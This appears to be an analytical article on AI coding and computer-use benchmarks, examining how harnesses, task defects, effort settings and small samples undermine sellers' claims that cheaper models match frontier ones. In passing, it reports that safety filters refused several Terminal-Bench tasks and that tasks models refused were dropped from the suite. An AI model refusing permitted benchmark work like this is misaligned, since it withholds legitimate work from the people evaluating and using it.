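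At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 mini can outscore the full GPT-5.4 if the two run in different harnesses, although the full model leads when both use Terminus-2 or both use Codex. Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark, lists the mini at 36.9% and the full model at 54.8% in Terminus-2. Adding the 30-point gap between the harnesses puts the mini at about 67% in Codex, well above the full model's score in Terminus-2.

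Comparisons between companies' published scores have the same weakness. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives two scores for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 88.0% from OpenAI and about 81% from Anthropic's tests in another harness. It also lists a score of 84.3% both from OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, and from Anthropic for the much more expensive Claude Fable 5. The Terminal-Bench team's figures for the same version are 75.7% for Luna and 83.8% for Fable 5, a gap of 8 points. Differences in harness, effort level, machines and time limits could all have contributed to the apparent tie.

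A model's working time may vary between runs, even with the same tester and set-up. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because its service responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured the effect.

### Defects in 28 of 89 tasks

Before releasing Terminal-Bench 2.0 in November 2025, its developers had people review the tasks, had language models audit them, and tried to exploit the checkers. Within months, more than 50 user reports of faulty tasks were still open. Buchanan and colleagues combined these reports with records of earlier attempts and reviews by AI agents, re-ran the reference solutions, and let the benchmark's maintainers decide on each repair. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. The repaired suite came out in May 2026 as Terminal-Bench 2.1.

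In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions did not match what the checker tested. Twelve tasks had broken because an external dependency, such as a software package or website, had changed. Eight had environment problems, often too little memory or time. Some tasks had more than one defect. Defects may be similarly common in other benchmarks, since OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks in another coding suite, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

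Some repairs changed pass rates a lot. Across all the agents tested, the pass rate on the task polyglot-c-py rose from 5% to 80% once the checker stopped rejecting valid solutions. The rate on another task, overfull-hbox, fell from 53% to 37%, because a broken environment had let the old checker accept wrong answers. Over the whole suite, the repairs changed an agent's score by about 4 points on average, and five tasks account for more than 3 of those points.

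After 28 tasks were repaired, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, 12.1 points, according to Terminal-Bench (2026), while Snorkel AI's figures show GPT-5.4 mini in Terminus-2 losing 0.9. Nineteen of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs made little difference to agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

This pattern makes false claims of a match more likely. If every solution to a task fails, both models score zero on it, which narrows the gap between their averages. If a tenth of a suite's tasks are like that, a 10-point gap on the sound tasks becomes a 9-point gap overall, and a weaker model is slightly more likely to fall within the margin.

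Two careful repairs of the same defect can also produce tasks of different difficulty. The Chinese company Z.ai had already published a corrected version of the suite. Where an instruction and its checker did not match, Z.ai changed the instruction to state what the checker required, which gives the agent part of the solution. The 2.1 repairs more often changed the checker to accept any correct answer. Scores on corrected versions of Terminal-Bench are therefore comparable only if they use the same corrected version.

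### What a stable ranking implies for a tie

Although individual scores moved by up to 12 points, the order of the agents hardly changed. Buchanan and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. For n agents without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where d is the number of places that an agent moved. Across 19 agents, ρ was 0.958, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.881 to 0.979, and no agent moved more than three places.

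That is good evidence that an agent near the top of the 2.0 leaderboard really was better than one near the bottom, but it is very little evidence about which of two neighbouring agents was better. ρ can stay close to 1 even when many neighbours swap places. If the first and second agents had swapped, then the third and fourth, and so on down the list, with only the last agent staying put, eighteen agents would have moved one place each. Σd² would be 18 and ρ would be 0.984, which is higher than the value observed.

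The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, which determines whether two models match. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than 7 points higher on version 2.1 than its version 2.0 score predicted. An agent that tied with it on version 2.0 and improved by the predicted amount would be more than 7 points behind it on version 2.1.

Moving to a new version of the benchmark can also turn a gap into a near tie. In Terminus-2, GPT-5.4 led Gemini 3 Flash, a model from Google's faster and cheaper line, by 3.4 points on the old version and 0.6 on the new one. Some of that change may be due to chance, since the agents attempted the tasks again.

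### Terminal-Bench 4.0: fewer tasks and more time

In July 2026 the developers replaced the suite with Terminal-Bench 3.0, which had 74 harder tasks, and in August they revised it again. For version 4.0, they followed Anthropic's method, running the tasks with a lot of spare time, processing power and memory to find settings that would not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit. Frontier models rarely or never reach it, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did, and it used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, about three times as many as the larger Opus 5.

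With so much time available, speed hardly affects the score. That makes 4.0 a better test of whether a fast model is as capable as a slow one, but anyone who cares about speed has to measure it separately.

The team also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight were *saturated*, meaning every current model the team considered solved them in all five attempts. Of the other six, two were tasks that models refused to do, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

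The table compares official scores, in percent, on three versions of Terminal-Bench. The scores and costs for 4.0 come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Each cost covers the model's full run.

| Model | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | Cost of 4.0 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8 | 33.8 | 44.5 | $7,300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 34.4 | 37.3 | $2,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 21.1 | 23.6 | $6,500 |
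| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4 | 20.8 | 21.5 | $1,700 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7 | 14.3 | 17.3 | $300 |

GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 at about 40% lower cost, but it was 7 points behind on 4.0. Removing tasks can't explain this alone, because Fable 5's average rose from the equivalent of 25.0 solved tasks to 29.4 on the smaller suite, while Sol's fell from 25.5 to 24.6. The cause is unclear because version 4.0 changed the time limits, the machines and 19 tasks at once, and the models' effort settings may also have changed.

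GPT-5.6 Terra's near-tie with Opus 4.8 has lasted better. The gap was 0.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 0.3 on 3.0 and 2.1 on 4.0, where Terra cost about a quarter as much. Snorkel AI gives margins of ±3.3 for Terra and ±3.6 for Opus. If these are 95% margins, Terra could be anywhere from 7 points behind Opus to 3 points ahead on 4.0. Terra would then not pass a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin, even though this pair has the most consistent record in the table.

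Those margins cover only the variation between runs on the same 66 tasks. Opus 5.5, which leads the 4.0 table with 64.8%, has a margin of ±3.1 points. For new tasks of the same kind, the margin must also include task-sampling error, which widens it to about ±10 points on the same assumption and with five attempts per task.

Removing tasks widens the intervals slightly further. For a model that solves half the tasks in a single run, the standard error is 5.3 points on 89 tasks, 5.8 on 74 and 6.2 on 66. A single faulty task can have a larger effect. If its checker always rejects the reference model's correct solution and accepts the fast model's, the gap shifts by 1.4 points on a 74-task suite, and extra runs won't correct this.

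Removing saturated tasks loses no evidence about a gap between the models, because both solve them every time. It does make a fixed margin stricter, since 5 points equals 3.7 tasks out of 74 but only 3.3 out of 66. A tester who reuses a margin from an older version should check how many tasks it represents.

The team now numbers its versions to show which old results remain usable. When the first number changes, as from 3.0 to 4.0, models have to attempt the tasks again. A change in the second number means only the checkers have changed, so testers can regrade saved attempts. By late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, an archived leaderboard, also listed results for version 4.1, with Opus 5.5 at 65.8%. With five attempts at each of 66 tasks, that 1-point rise would take only about three more passes in 330 attempts.

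## Composer 2.5 and SWE-2: near-ties claimed by makers of coding tools

Cursor and Cognition each sell a coding tool, train a model to run inside it, and maintain a private benchmark for comparing that model with its rivals. Cognition's tool is Devin, an agent that works on software projects with little supervision. In 2026 each company announced a model that scored within a point of a frontier model at a much lower price. Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, and Cognition released SWE-2 in September.

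### A gap of 0.1 points on 89 tasks

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Cursor's *Composer* lists Composer 2.5 at 69.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 69.4% and GPT-5.5 at 82.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, the three models score within 3 points of each other. The Decoder's headline that Composer 2.5 matches both rivals therefore fits Opus on these two benchmarks, but not GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench.

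With one run of 89 tasks, a score near 69% has a standard error of about 4.9 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 4.9 × √2, or 6.9 points, so its 95% interval extends about 13.5 points either way. Composer 2.5 could therefore be more than 13 points worse or better than Opus 4.7.

Cursor doesn't state how many runs produced either score, but neither could come from a single run of all 89 tasks. Each task is marked pass or fail, so 61 successes give 68.5% and 62 give 69.7%. An average of 69.3% requires at least three full runs, and 69.4% requires at least four. Fewer runs would be enough if the tester left out some tasks, since 61 out of 88 is also 69.3%.

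Suppose Composer had three runs and Opus four, and two thirds of the variance in a single run's score came from randomness between runs, as in Miller's example. The interval for these 89 tasks would then be about 6 points either way, which is still too wide to establish a match within a 5-point margin. It would be wider for new tasks.

Cursor took the public scores of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 from their makers, so the harnesses and machines probably differed too. For the previous model, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* listed two Terminal-Bench scores for each rival. One was the maker's own figure, and the other came from Cursor's tests or, for Anthropic's models, from the official leaderboard's Claude Code results.

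| Model | Cursor's test or leaderboard | Maker's own score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.5 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.5 | 62.2 |
| GLM-5 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.1 | 59.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.3 | 50.8 |

Composer 2 scored 61.7%, which is 3.7 points above one of Opus 4.6's two scores and 3.7 points below the other. OpenAI's safety filters refused five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, and Cursor counted the refusals as failures. These refusals account for at most 5.6 points of GPT-5.4's 8.6-point gap and at most 3.4 points of GPT-5.3 Codex's 12.5-point gap.

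The maker's own score is the higher one for six of the seven models, so Cursor probably made the comparison harder for Composer 2.5 by using makers' scores for its rivals. However, when Cursor tested Composer 2, it added instructions to the Terminal-Bench prompts about where to put files and how to set up the environment. If it did the same for Composer 2.5, the model had extra help on tasks whose checkers are strict about such details.

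### What an independent tester found

An outside test of Composer 2.5, Artificial Analysis' *Cursor’s Composer 2.5* (2026), appeared on 20 May and put the model at 66% on Terminal-Bench. That is 3 points below Cursor's figure, a gap that chance could easily produce. The two testers differ more on how much the model improved over Composer 2, with Cursor's figures showing a gain of 7.6 points and Artificial Analysis' a gain of 2.

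The table shows the company's Coding Agent Index, which combines three coding tests.

| Model and effort | Harness | Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | Claude Code | 66 | $4.10 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | Codex | 65 | $4.82 |
| Composer 2.5 Fast | Cursor | 62 | $0.44 |
| Composer 2.5 standard | Cursor | 62 | $0.07 |

The two Composer rows are the same model served at different speeds. The index appears to be a simple average, since Composer 2.5's three scores of 66%, 47% and 72% average 62%. Composer 2 had an index of 48. Most of the 14-point rise came from a selection of hard SWE-Bench Pro tasks, where the score rose from 12% to 47%. Artificial Analysis describes that 47% as comparable with Opus 4.7 at max effort.

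This is a small deficit at roughly a tenth to a sixtieth of the cost. Running 100 tasks costs $410 with Opus and $7 with standard Composer. If index points roughly match the percentage of tasks completed, Composer fails about four more of them. It is then the better buy unless each extra failure costs the buyer more than about $100, for example in a developer's time. A subtle bug that reaches customers could easily cost more than that, but a failed test that the developer notices at once probably wouldn't.

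Composer's time advantage depends on the reference model's effort level. The Fast version averaged 6.7 minutes per task, while Opus 4.7 at medium effort in Claude Code took 5.8 and GPT-5.5 at medium effort in Cursor took 6.2. These medium-effort settings cost more than Composer but much less than the settings in the table.

### Comparing models or whole products

The newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports slightly updated index figures, with Composer 2.5 at 63, Opus 4.7 at 67 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 at 65 in Codex. It also reports that Composer 2.5 beat the other two models when they ran in Cursor's command-line tool.

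A shared harness removes one difference between the models, but the test still isn't neutral. Cursor trained Composer by reinforcement learning in a simulated version of this harness, with the same tools, while Opus and GPT-5.5 had to use tools their makers didn't design. In the comparison that used separate harnesses, a better score may come from the harness rather than the model.

As on Terminal-Bench, changing the harness can shift a score by far more than the 3 or 4 points at issue. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% in one harness and 50.7% in another. The suite has 731 tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain a 12-point gap.

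*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tests which parts of an agent matter most by changing five of them, separately and in combination. The researchers gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as using images to estimate galaxies' redshift, which is related to their distance. A published specialist model for each task was available on the machine, and the agent had to decide whether to use it and work out how.

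The researchers varied the size of the agent's own model, using three models from the Qwen3.5 family, and its time limit, from 5 to 20 minutes. They also varied how it reasoned and how strongly they prompted it to check its answer. The fifth factor was how much information the agent received. Some agents got only the task, others also learned which specialist model was relevant or how to call it, and the best-informed got a full recipe. Combining every option gave 432 configurations for each task.

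The information available to the agent had the largest effect on the score, ahead of the time limit and the size of the model. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information, or a capable enough model, to use it. Telling the agent to verify its work hardly changed its behavior, but giving it a dedicated verification tool changed it a lot. About 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

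The ranking of these causes may not carry over to commercial coding tools, because the experiment used one family of models on four tasks, and a full recipe is more help than a coding tool can normally give. But the mechanism is relevant, because a harness that searches the codebase well and shows the model the right file supplies information that a model in a plainer harness has to find for itself. Composer gets information about recently used files and a search tool that finds code by meaning.

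Most buyers should therefore compare whole products, because that is what they will use. Buyers of Composer 2.5 have little choice, since Cursor sells it only in its own products and a kit for building agents on top of them. A developer who already works in Cursor and is choosing a model there should look at the results in Cursor's harness. Someone building a separate agent would need a test in that agent, which neither comparison provides.

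### CursorBench at default and maximum effort

CursorBench tasks come from sessions in which Cursor's engineers asked an agent for help. The harness restores the codebase, gives the model the request and runs the model as the product would.

In one task from the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, an engineer complains that a program reports failure after three attempts, although the second and third succeeded. The agent has to compare the code with server logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in a build tool, which translates the source code in a way that lets an error from one attempt carry over to the next.

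Such requests are short but require large code changes. The median CursorBench request is 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks that Cursor examined. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual.

Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on version 3.1, which was current at its launch. Whether it beat its rivals depended on their effort settings.

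| Model | Default effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.6 (extra high) | 64.8 (max) |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.2 (medium) | 64.3 (extra high) |

Composer leads both models at their default settings and trails both at their highest. The default comparison matters to the many users who never change the settings. It is a poor measure of what the models can do, because each company chooses a default that balances ability against time and cost, and GPT-5.5's default is two levels below its highest setting. Cursor averages results over several passes but doesn't give the number of passes or tasks with these scores, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for a gap of 1 or 2 points.

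Version 3.2 added tasks on following instructions and using advanced tools. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) preserves Cursor's July results. Composer 2.5 scored 56.1% at $0.44 per task, and Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort got the same score at $2.81 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 53.8% at medium effort and 58.4% at both higher levels.

### The harder CursorBench 4.0

Cursor later replaced these tasks with longer and harder ones. Cursor lists Composer 2.5 at 27.7% on version 4.0, which ranks 73rd of 81 combinations of model and effort level. Opus 5.5 at max effort leads with 57.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort has 51.8%.

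Most of the models at the top are newer than Composer 2.5, so that ranking mainly shows how quickly a match with the frontier goes out of date. Looking at models that appear in both versions helps show whether Composer did worse on harder tasks.

| Model and effort | Version 3.2 | Version 4.0 | Cost per task on 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 67.2 | 41.7 | $8.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, max | 61.1 | 35.9 | $1.03 |
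| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 56.9 | 30.8 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 56.8 | 29.4 | $0.25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 56.1 | 27.7 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 54.2 | 30.7 | $1.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, medium | 50.3 | 27.6 | $0.64 |

Composer lost 28 points from version 3.2 to version 4.0, slightly more than the others, which lost between 23 and 27. It led GPT-5.6 Terra at medium effort by almost 6 points on 3.2, but the two are level on 4.0. Its deficit against GPT-5.6 Sol grew from 11 points to 14. It is hard to tell how much of this is chance without knowing the number of tasks.

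Composer's price advantage shrank more clearly. GPT-5.6 Luna at high effort scored slightly higher than Composer at about a third of the cost, and Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort scored 30.9% for $0.08. The version 4.0 table omits Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so we can't tell from it whether Composer's original near-ties would have held on harder tasks.

In version 4.1, Cursor changed the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time. Composer 2.5 is no longer in the table. Other models' scores moved by several points. Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort fell from 42.3% to 37.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort rose from 52.9% to 56.5%. As with Terminal-Bench, scores from different versions are not comparable.

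### SWE-1.5 and the word "near"

Cognition made a looser claim for an earlier model, SWE-1.5. *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025) described the model's performance on SWE-Bench Pro as "near-SOTA", or close to the state of the art. The model produced up to 950 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, 13 times as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

AIgazine reports that SWE-1.5 scored 40.1% on 731 tasks. With that many tasks, one run has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the difference between two similar models has a 95% interval of about ±5 points. The suite is therefore large enough to test usefully for a match. But "near" has no defined margin, so only a very large gap could contradict the claim.

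Cognition's next model, SWE-1.6, came from the same pretrained model and ran at the same speed. AIgazine reports that a preview version scored 51.7% on the suite, compared with 53.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses each rival's best score from three harnesses, which favors the rivals. It also reports that the preview version tended to overthink and check its own work excessively, which can use up the time saved by fast token output.

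### SWE-2 on Cognition's own benchmark

Cognition reports that SWE-2 scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, compared with 50.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, at 64% lower cost. The 50.0% is the average of five runs of 100 tasks, at max effort in Cognition's own Devin harness. SWE-2 is cheaper to use, but it is still a large model. LLMReference's *SWE-2* explains that Cognition built it by further training Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

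Cognition also created the benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The 100 hardest make up the Main set. The projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and set the criteria for accepting a code change. They spent more than 40 hours on each task.

The criteria cover more than whether the program works. One task is to write a function that prints every warning in a C++ project in the same way. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, but if someone later sent warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had therefore made correct use of the function a *blocker*, a requirement that a solution must meet to be accepted.

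A solution that misses any blocker scores zero. One that meets them all earns a weighted share of the points for the blockers and for lesser qualities such as readability. The headline score averages these points, so it differs from the share of solutions that a maintainer would accept, which Cognition reports separately.

For a score near 50% on 100 tasks, the standard error of one run is at most 5 points. Assuming again that two thirds of the variance comes from the run, five runs of each model give a 95% interval of about 5 points on either side of the 0.9-point gap. SWE-2 could be anywhere from 6 points worse than Fable 5.1 to 4 points better on these tasks. This is much better evidence than a single run on Terminal-Bench, but it doesn't quite establish a match within a 5-point margin.

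Cognition tests each model at every effort level and reports the best result. This favours models with many levels, because the highest of several averages is partly due to luck. Under the same assumptions, a model with five equally good levels would gain about 2 points on average from this rule, which is more than the gap between SWE-2 and Fable 5.1.

LLMReference's *FrontierCode Main* shows that Fable 5.1 got its best result at medium effort. But on CursorBench 4.0, its score rises at every step from low to max effort, and its cost per task rises from $5.44 to $17.28. The cost comparison would therefore probably have favored Cognition's SWE-2 even more if Fable had run at max effort.

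The two models also ran in different harnesses. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the suite uses harnesses such as Claude Code, Codex and Devin, depending on the model. Agents may use the internet, but Cognition gives zero to any attempt that it judges to have looked up a solution. That rule is sensible for tasks based on public projects, but it means Cognition decides which attempts by its own model and by rival models broke the rule.

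Outsiders can't repeat the comparison without Cognition's help because the company keeps the tasks private, though Lu and colleagues offer the evaluation to other model makers. Cognition also hasn't released SWE-2's weights, and at launch the model was available only in Devin's desktop and command-line tools. An independent tester could run SWE-2 there on other tasks, as Artificial Analysis did with Composer, but couldn't check the 50.0%.

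### The argument over benchmarks that sellers own

Cursor and Cognition have good reasons for writing their own tests. Public tasks leak into training data, and a model that has seen the answers can score well without being able to do the work. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites OpenAI's decision to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that frontier models could reproduce some reference solutions from memory.

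Leaks and narrow tasks also make false matches more likely. On SWE-bench Verified, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3%, close to GPT-5's 74.9%. Cursor argues that broader tests, such as Terminal-Bench, show a wider gap between them.

A company whose engineers use agents all day has a supply of tasks that no model has seen. It can also grade qualities that ordinary tests miss. Lu and colleagues estimate that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks, although this is Cognition's analysis of its own product.

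Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because Cursor offers every major frontier model alongside its own. Cursor does earn money when its customers use rivals' models, and recommending bad ones would harm its product. But Anthropic has an interest in Cursor seeming neutral, since the article presents Cursor's favourable assessment of Claude Fable 5.

The published results are some evidence that neither company simply wrote a test its own model would win. Cursor placed its own model 73rd of 81, and Cognition launched FrontierCode with Claude Opus 4.8 in first place.

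CursorBench can favor Cursor's models even if nobody intends to mislead. Cursor trains its models in its own harness on tasks that imitate Cursor sessions, and it takes CursorBench tasks from Cursor sessions. It also tracked CursorBench scores during Composer 2's training. Even if no test task enters the training data, developers who repeatedly see the score tend to keep the changes that raise it.

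Cognition's work on another model shows how much familiar tasks can affect results. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to find bugs and measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses bugs or reports false ones. Training eliminated the model's 0.09 gap with Claude Opus 4.6 on internal tests that resembled the training data, but only narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.29 on tests that did not. A company that published only the first result could truthfully claim to match a frontier model, and readers would not see the remaining gap on unfamiliar tasks.

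A company that controls the harness can also tune it more for one model than for another. LLMReference notes that Cursor attributed part of Claude Fable 5.2's score on CursorBench to improvements in the prompt and harness. This work helps customers, but outsiders can't tell whether Cursor did as much of it for every model.

A seller can also have a commercial interest in models other than its own. Cursor now trains models with SpaceXAI and has taken the name Grok Build. It properly disclosed that Grok 4.5's training data gave the model an advantage on CursorBench 3.2, so its score of 66.7% can't be compared directly with other models' scores.

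*When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) accepts Cursor's case against saturated public benchmarks but objects that the evidence for CursorBench comes mainly from within Cursor's own system. That objection seems fair, and it seems to apply to FrontierCode too. Both suites are useful for choosing a model within the seller's product, but any evidence they give that the seller's model matches a rival's needs confirmation from tasks the seller didn't write.

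### What a seller could release

Self-reporting alone doesn't make a score wrong. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, agreed with independent runs. Agent benchmarks have more settings that can differ, so a score needs more documentation before others can check it. A seller could release most of this without exposing its private tasks:

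- The result of every attempt, under an anonymous label for each task. This would reveal the number of tasks and runs and allow a paired comparison.
- The harness version, prompts, effort level, time limit and machine settings for each model, with rivals' scores both in the seller's harness and in their own.
- Scores and costs at every effort level, as Cursor already publishes for CursorBench.
- Old tasks and their graders once a new version replaces them. Cognition has moved on to FrontierCode 2.0, and its tasks come from open-source projects, so it could do this more easily than Cursor, whose tasks may contain private code.
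- A description of how the training tasks and test tasks were collected, and a score on a suite from a different source.
- Access for an independent tester to run the private suite on any model, and an interface through which others can run the seller's model in a different harness.

DeepSWE, a coding benchmark that publishes its results, meets several of these conditions. Epoch AI reports that all current DeepSWE entries use the same basic harness and attempt the full suite four times, and that the leaderboard includes confidence intervals. Together AI, which sells access to the open model Kimi K3, used DeepSWE to argue that K3 "matches Claude Fable 5 on quality". K3 had a pass@1 of 68.5% at $4.65 per attempt, and Fable had 69.9% at $13.41.

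Each model made four attempts at each task, so Together AI could also report how consistent they were. Fable solved 58 tasks in all four attempts, compared with K3's 45, although K3 had a slightly higher pass@4 (89.4% compared with 88.5%).

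## Navigator n2 and Holo3 on OSWorld: a maker's own score and an official re-run

Makers of computer-use models usually support their claims with scores on one of two versions of OSWorld. OSWorld 2.0 has long tasks, and most of its recent scores come from the models' makers. OSWorld-Verified has short tasks, and its developers at XLANG Lab run some of the models themselves. In 2026, Yutori's small model Navigator n2 came within a few points of a frontier model on OSWorld 2.0, and H Company's small model Holo3 did the same on OSWorld-Verified.

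Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026), a launch post from 26 August, introduces a model with 27 billion parameters that works through the mouse and keyboard, the command line and short programs. It scored 65.2% on OSWorld 2.0 at $1.46 per task. The post's comparison table lists Claude Fable 5 at 66.1%, less than a point higher. Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent results, lists prices for Fable 5 that are 20 times n2's per input token and 12.5 times n2's per output token. Yutori calls n2 "frontier-level" but doesn't claim outright that it matches Fable 5.

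### Partial credit and finished tasks

The 65.2% is a partial score (the average share of checkpoints met), so it doesn't mean n2 completed about two thirds of its tasks. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

Suppose two models each attempt ten expense claims. Model A completes four and earns 40% of the credit on each of the other six, so its partial score is (4 + 6 × 0.4) / 10, or 64%. Model B completes one and earns 60% on each of the other nine, so its partial score is (1 + 9 × 0.6) / 10, which is also 64%. The accounts department gets four valid claims from A but only one from B, and it has to find and repair the failures, six from A and nine from B.

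The two scores are related by

P = B + (1 − B) × q

where P is the partial score, B is the binary score and q is the average credit on unfinished tasks. A model can reach the same P with a high B and a low q, or the other way round.

Leaderboards differ in which score they put first. XLANG Lab treats the binary score as the main one, and Epoch AI charts it. Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score because it separates systems better when they all complete few tasks. That is a good reason to track progress with the partial score, but the binary score matters more for a claim that one model can replace another where unfinished work has little value. For example, one OSWorld 2.0 task is to fill out a student visa application, which is not much use to the student without the required financial evidence.

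### The missing binary score

The launch post gives no binary score for n2, and neither does Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), which the company updated a week later. Steel.dev's list omits n2. Epoch AI takes its figures from XLANG Lab's official leaderboard. According to Yutori, that leaderboard had not changed since 25 June, two months before n2 came out.

Other systems' results give a rough idea of what the score might be. The last column in the table below, q, is calculated from the other two scores. All figures are percentages. The row for Qwen-CUA-Max, a computer-use model from Alibaba with more than a trillion parameters, comes from *Qwen-CUA* (2026).

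| System | Tester | Partial | Binary | Credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9 | 41.7 | 62 |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 73.0 | 28.3 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3 | 31.4 | 54 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9 | 32.0 | 51 |
| Navigator n2 | Yutori | 65.2 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7 | 27.3 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 54.8 | 20.6 | 43 |
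| Qwen-CUA-Max | Alibaba | 53.3 | 21.2 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | XLANG Lab | 49.5 | 13.0 | 42 |

If n2 earned the same credit on unfinished tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol, it completed about 32% of the tasks, and if it earned the same as Opus 5, it completed about 25%. Simular's agent has a lower binary score than Opus 5 in this table but a higher partial score, because it gets further on the tasks it doesn't finish. If n2 earned as much credit on unfinished tasks as Simular's agent, it completed only about 8%.

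Even with a poor binary score, n2 would still cost much less per completed task than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. At $1.46 per attempt, a completed task would cost about $6 if n2 completed 25% of tasks and about $18 if it completed 8%. The same calculation gives $196 for GPT-5.5 and about $350 for Opus 4.8, which cost $72.40 per attempt in XLANG Lab's tests. These figures leave out the cost of dealing with failures, which could be the larger part of the total if n2 fails more often.

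An average also doesn't show how results vary with task length. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that analysis completed a task that takes more than 163 minutes. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* adds that a larger step budget doesn't help on the longest tasks. Partial scores remain high on those tasks, so they could badly mislead a buyer with three-hour tasks.

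Chance alone could explain the 0.9-point gap between n2 and Fable 5. When scores lie between 0 and 1, their variance can't exceed p(1 − p), where p is their mean, so the standard error of a partial score of 65.2% on 108 tasks is at most 4.6 points. The standard error would be about 1.9 points if n2 completed a quarter of the tasks and earned exactly the same credit on all the others, which is unrealistically even. If Fable 5's results are spread similarly and each score comes from one run, the 95% margin of error for the difference is between 5 and 13 points. Yutori doesn't state how many runs it made.

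### How the step limit changes the result

Yutori's leaderboard also gives n2's partial scores at lower step limits. The scores for the other two models come from XLANG Lab.

| Step limit | Navigator n2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 45.5 | 46.7 | 20.3 |
| 300 | 62.0 | 49.5 | 39.8 |
| 500 | 65.2 | 49.5 | 49.1 |

At 150 steps, n2 and GPT-5.5 score about the same. At 300 steps, n2 leads by 12.5 points, and at 500 by 15.7. The gap at 500 steps is too large to be explained by chance, even if partial scores are spread as widely as possible.

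GPT-5.5 stops improving because it usually ends its attempt, successfully or not, well before the limit. It took an average of 95 steps when allowed 500. It often edits files directly or calls a program's interface instead of clicking through windows, and it can put several actions in one step. Opus 4.7, which was limited to one action per step in these runs, took an average of 318 steps, so a limit of 150 cuts off many of its attempts.

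n2 ran with batched actions, so its 25-point lead over Opus 4.7 at 150 steps partly reflects a difference in the harness. Batching hardly changed Opus 4.7's partial score at 500 steps, but it could matter a lot when steps are scarce.

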